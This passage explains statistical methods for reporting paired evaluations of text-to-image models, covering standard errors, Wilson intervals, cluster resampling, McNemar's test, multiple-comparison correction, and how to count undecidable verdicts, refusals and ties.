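A test uses only some of the possible pairs, so another selection would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between such selections. For a pass-or-fail score, it is

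√[p(1 − p) / n].

The sample size for a both-pass rate is the number of pairs. Stable Diffusion passed both prompts in 19 of 100 pairs, a rate with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 27%. Using the 200 prompts as the sample size would understate the standard error as 2.8 points.

The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For the zero one-sided pairs out of 100 in *SpatialBench-UC*, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that another 100 pairs could never include one. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it for linguistic minimal pairs. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7% for 0 out of 100, and 12.5% to 27.8% for 19 out of 100.

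Confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from missing verdicts. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error for a score of 19% would be 0.4 points, but if the other 81% of pairs had no verdict, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

#### Related pairs

The standard error also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often wrong. *SpatialBench-UC* has 100 prompt pairs but only 50 object pairs, because it tests each object pair with one left/right prompt pair and one above/below prompt pair. If the detector can't recognize one of the objects, both prompt pairs are likely to be undecided. In the worst case, the two always have the same outcome, and the test contains only 50 independent results. The standard error for Stable Diffusion would then be 5.5 points instead of 3.9.

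The effect can be much larger when more items belong together. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for such groups, called clusters. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times as large. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Equivalent prompts form clusters as translations do, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one cluster.

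A common solution is to resample whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For *SpatialBench-UC*, this would work as follows:

1. Draw 50 pairs of objects at random from the original 50, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the prompts and pictures that belong to each selected pair, and calculate the both-pass rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

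This also accounts for the dependence among the four pictures for each prompt. Some dependence between pairs remains, because the 50 pairs use only 33 kinds of object. If cats are hard to detect, for example, that can affect several pairs.

### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, the pairs that both pass or both fail don't help to show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs on which they differ. If the models are equally good, each of these pairs is like a coin toss between them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend calculating the probability directly from the coin tosses. An older approximation uses the statistic

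(b − g)² / (b + g),

where b is the number of pairs that only the first model passes and g is the number that only the second passes.

GLIGEN passed 74 pairs and BoxDiff passed 66, so there must be eight more pairs that only GLIGEN passed than pairs that only BoxDiff passed. The published totals don't show how many pairs each method passed alone. The table lists some possible counts, treating undecided pairs as not passed. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two methods were equally good.

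| Only BoxDiff passed | Only GLIGEN passed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.06 |
| 26 | 34 | 0.37 |

The same two scores could therefore be strong evidence that GLIGEN is better or almost no evidence. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference is significant only if BoxDiff passed at most two pairs that GLIGEN failed. A paper can solve this problem by publishing the result for every pair, or at least the two numbers in the first two columns.

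Treating two models' scores as if they came from separate tests can hide real differences between the models. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models that are each right about half of the time and disagree on 10% of items. Ignoring the fact that both models were tested on the same items would make the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large.

McNemar's test has the same problem with related pairs as the simple standard error. If pairs share objects, it is better to resample the objects and calculate the difference between the models each time. Comparing many models also requires a correction. Ten models make 45 comparisons, and if all ten were equally good, about two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. *evalci* can apply Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 45 p-values to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so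 on.

### A table for reporting pairs

Readers can calculate most of these quantities themselves if a report gives all six combinations of verdicts. The invented numbers below describe 400 pairs of pictures, each pair generated from equivalent prompts with the same seed.

| Verdicts | Pairs | Share (%) | Could both be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS and PASS | 180 | 45 | Yes, both are |
| PASS and FAIL | 40 | 10 | No |
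| FAIL and FAIL | 20 | 5 | No |
| PASS and UNDECIDABLE | 60 | 15 | Possibly |
| FAIL and UNDECIDABLE | 20 | 5 | No |
| UNDECIDABLE and UNDECIDABLE | 80 | 20 | Possibly |

The true both-pass rate is between 45% and 80% (45 + 15 + 20). If the report had put all pairs with an undecidable picture in one column, the upper limit would have been 85%, because readers couldn't have excluded the 20 pairs with a known failure.

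The layouts match in at least 50% of pairs, where both pictures pass or both fail, and differ in at least 10%. The other 40% were not fully judged and could match or differ, so the layouts differ in 10% to 50% of all pairs. Among the 240 fully judged pairs, they differ in 16.7%.

The table also shows that, of the 800 single pictures, 460 passed, 100 failed and 240 had no verdict, so coverage is 70%. Splitting the 40 one-sided pairs by which prompt passed can help show whether the wording matters. If "left of" passed in 35 and "right of" in five, it probably does. If the split is 20 to 20, the differences may be random.

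#### Refusals and ties

If the model being tested refuses to answer or to draw a picture, the result should normally count as FAIL because there is no correct output. This differs from an abstention by the judge, where the picture may still be correct. Refusals should also be counted separately, because a safety filter blocking a prompt about a knife is not evidence of whether the model understands "left". If there are many refusals, the report can also show the results without the affected pairs. A refusal on one side of an equivalence pair is not a contradiction about the layout, so those pairs should be left out of the contradiction rate.

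Ties can be handled similarly. If a dual encoder gives two captions exactly the same score, it hasn't chosen between them, and Winoground's rules count this as a failure. If the people judging a picture are evenly split, the outcome is unknown and the verdict should be UNDECIDABLE. When two objects are at nearly the same horizontal position, UNDECIDABLE should be used only for borderline layouts, which do not include a cat directly above a chair.
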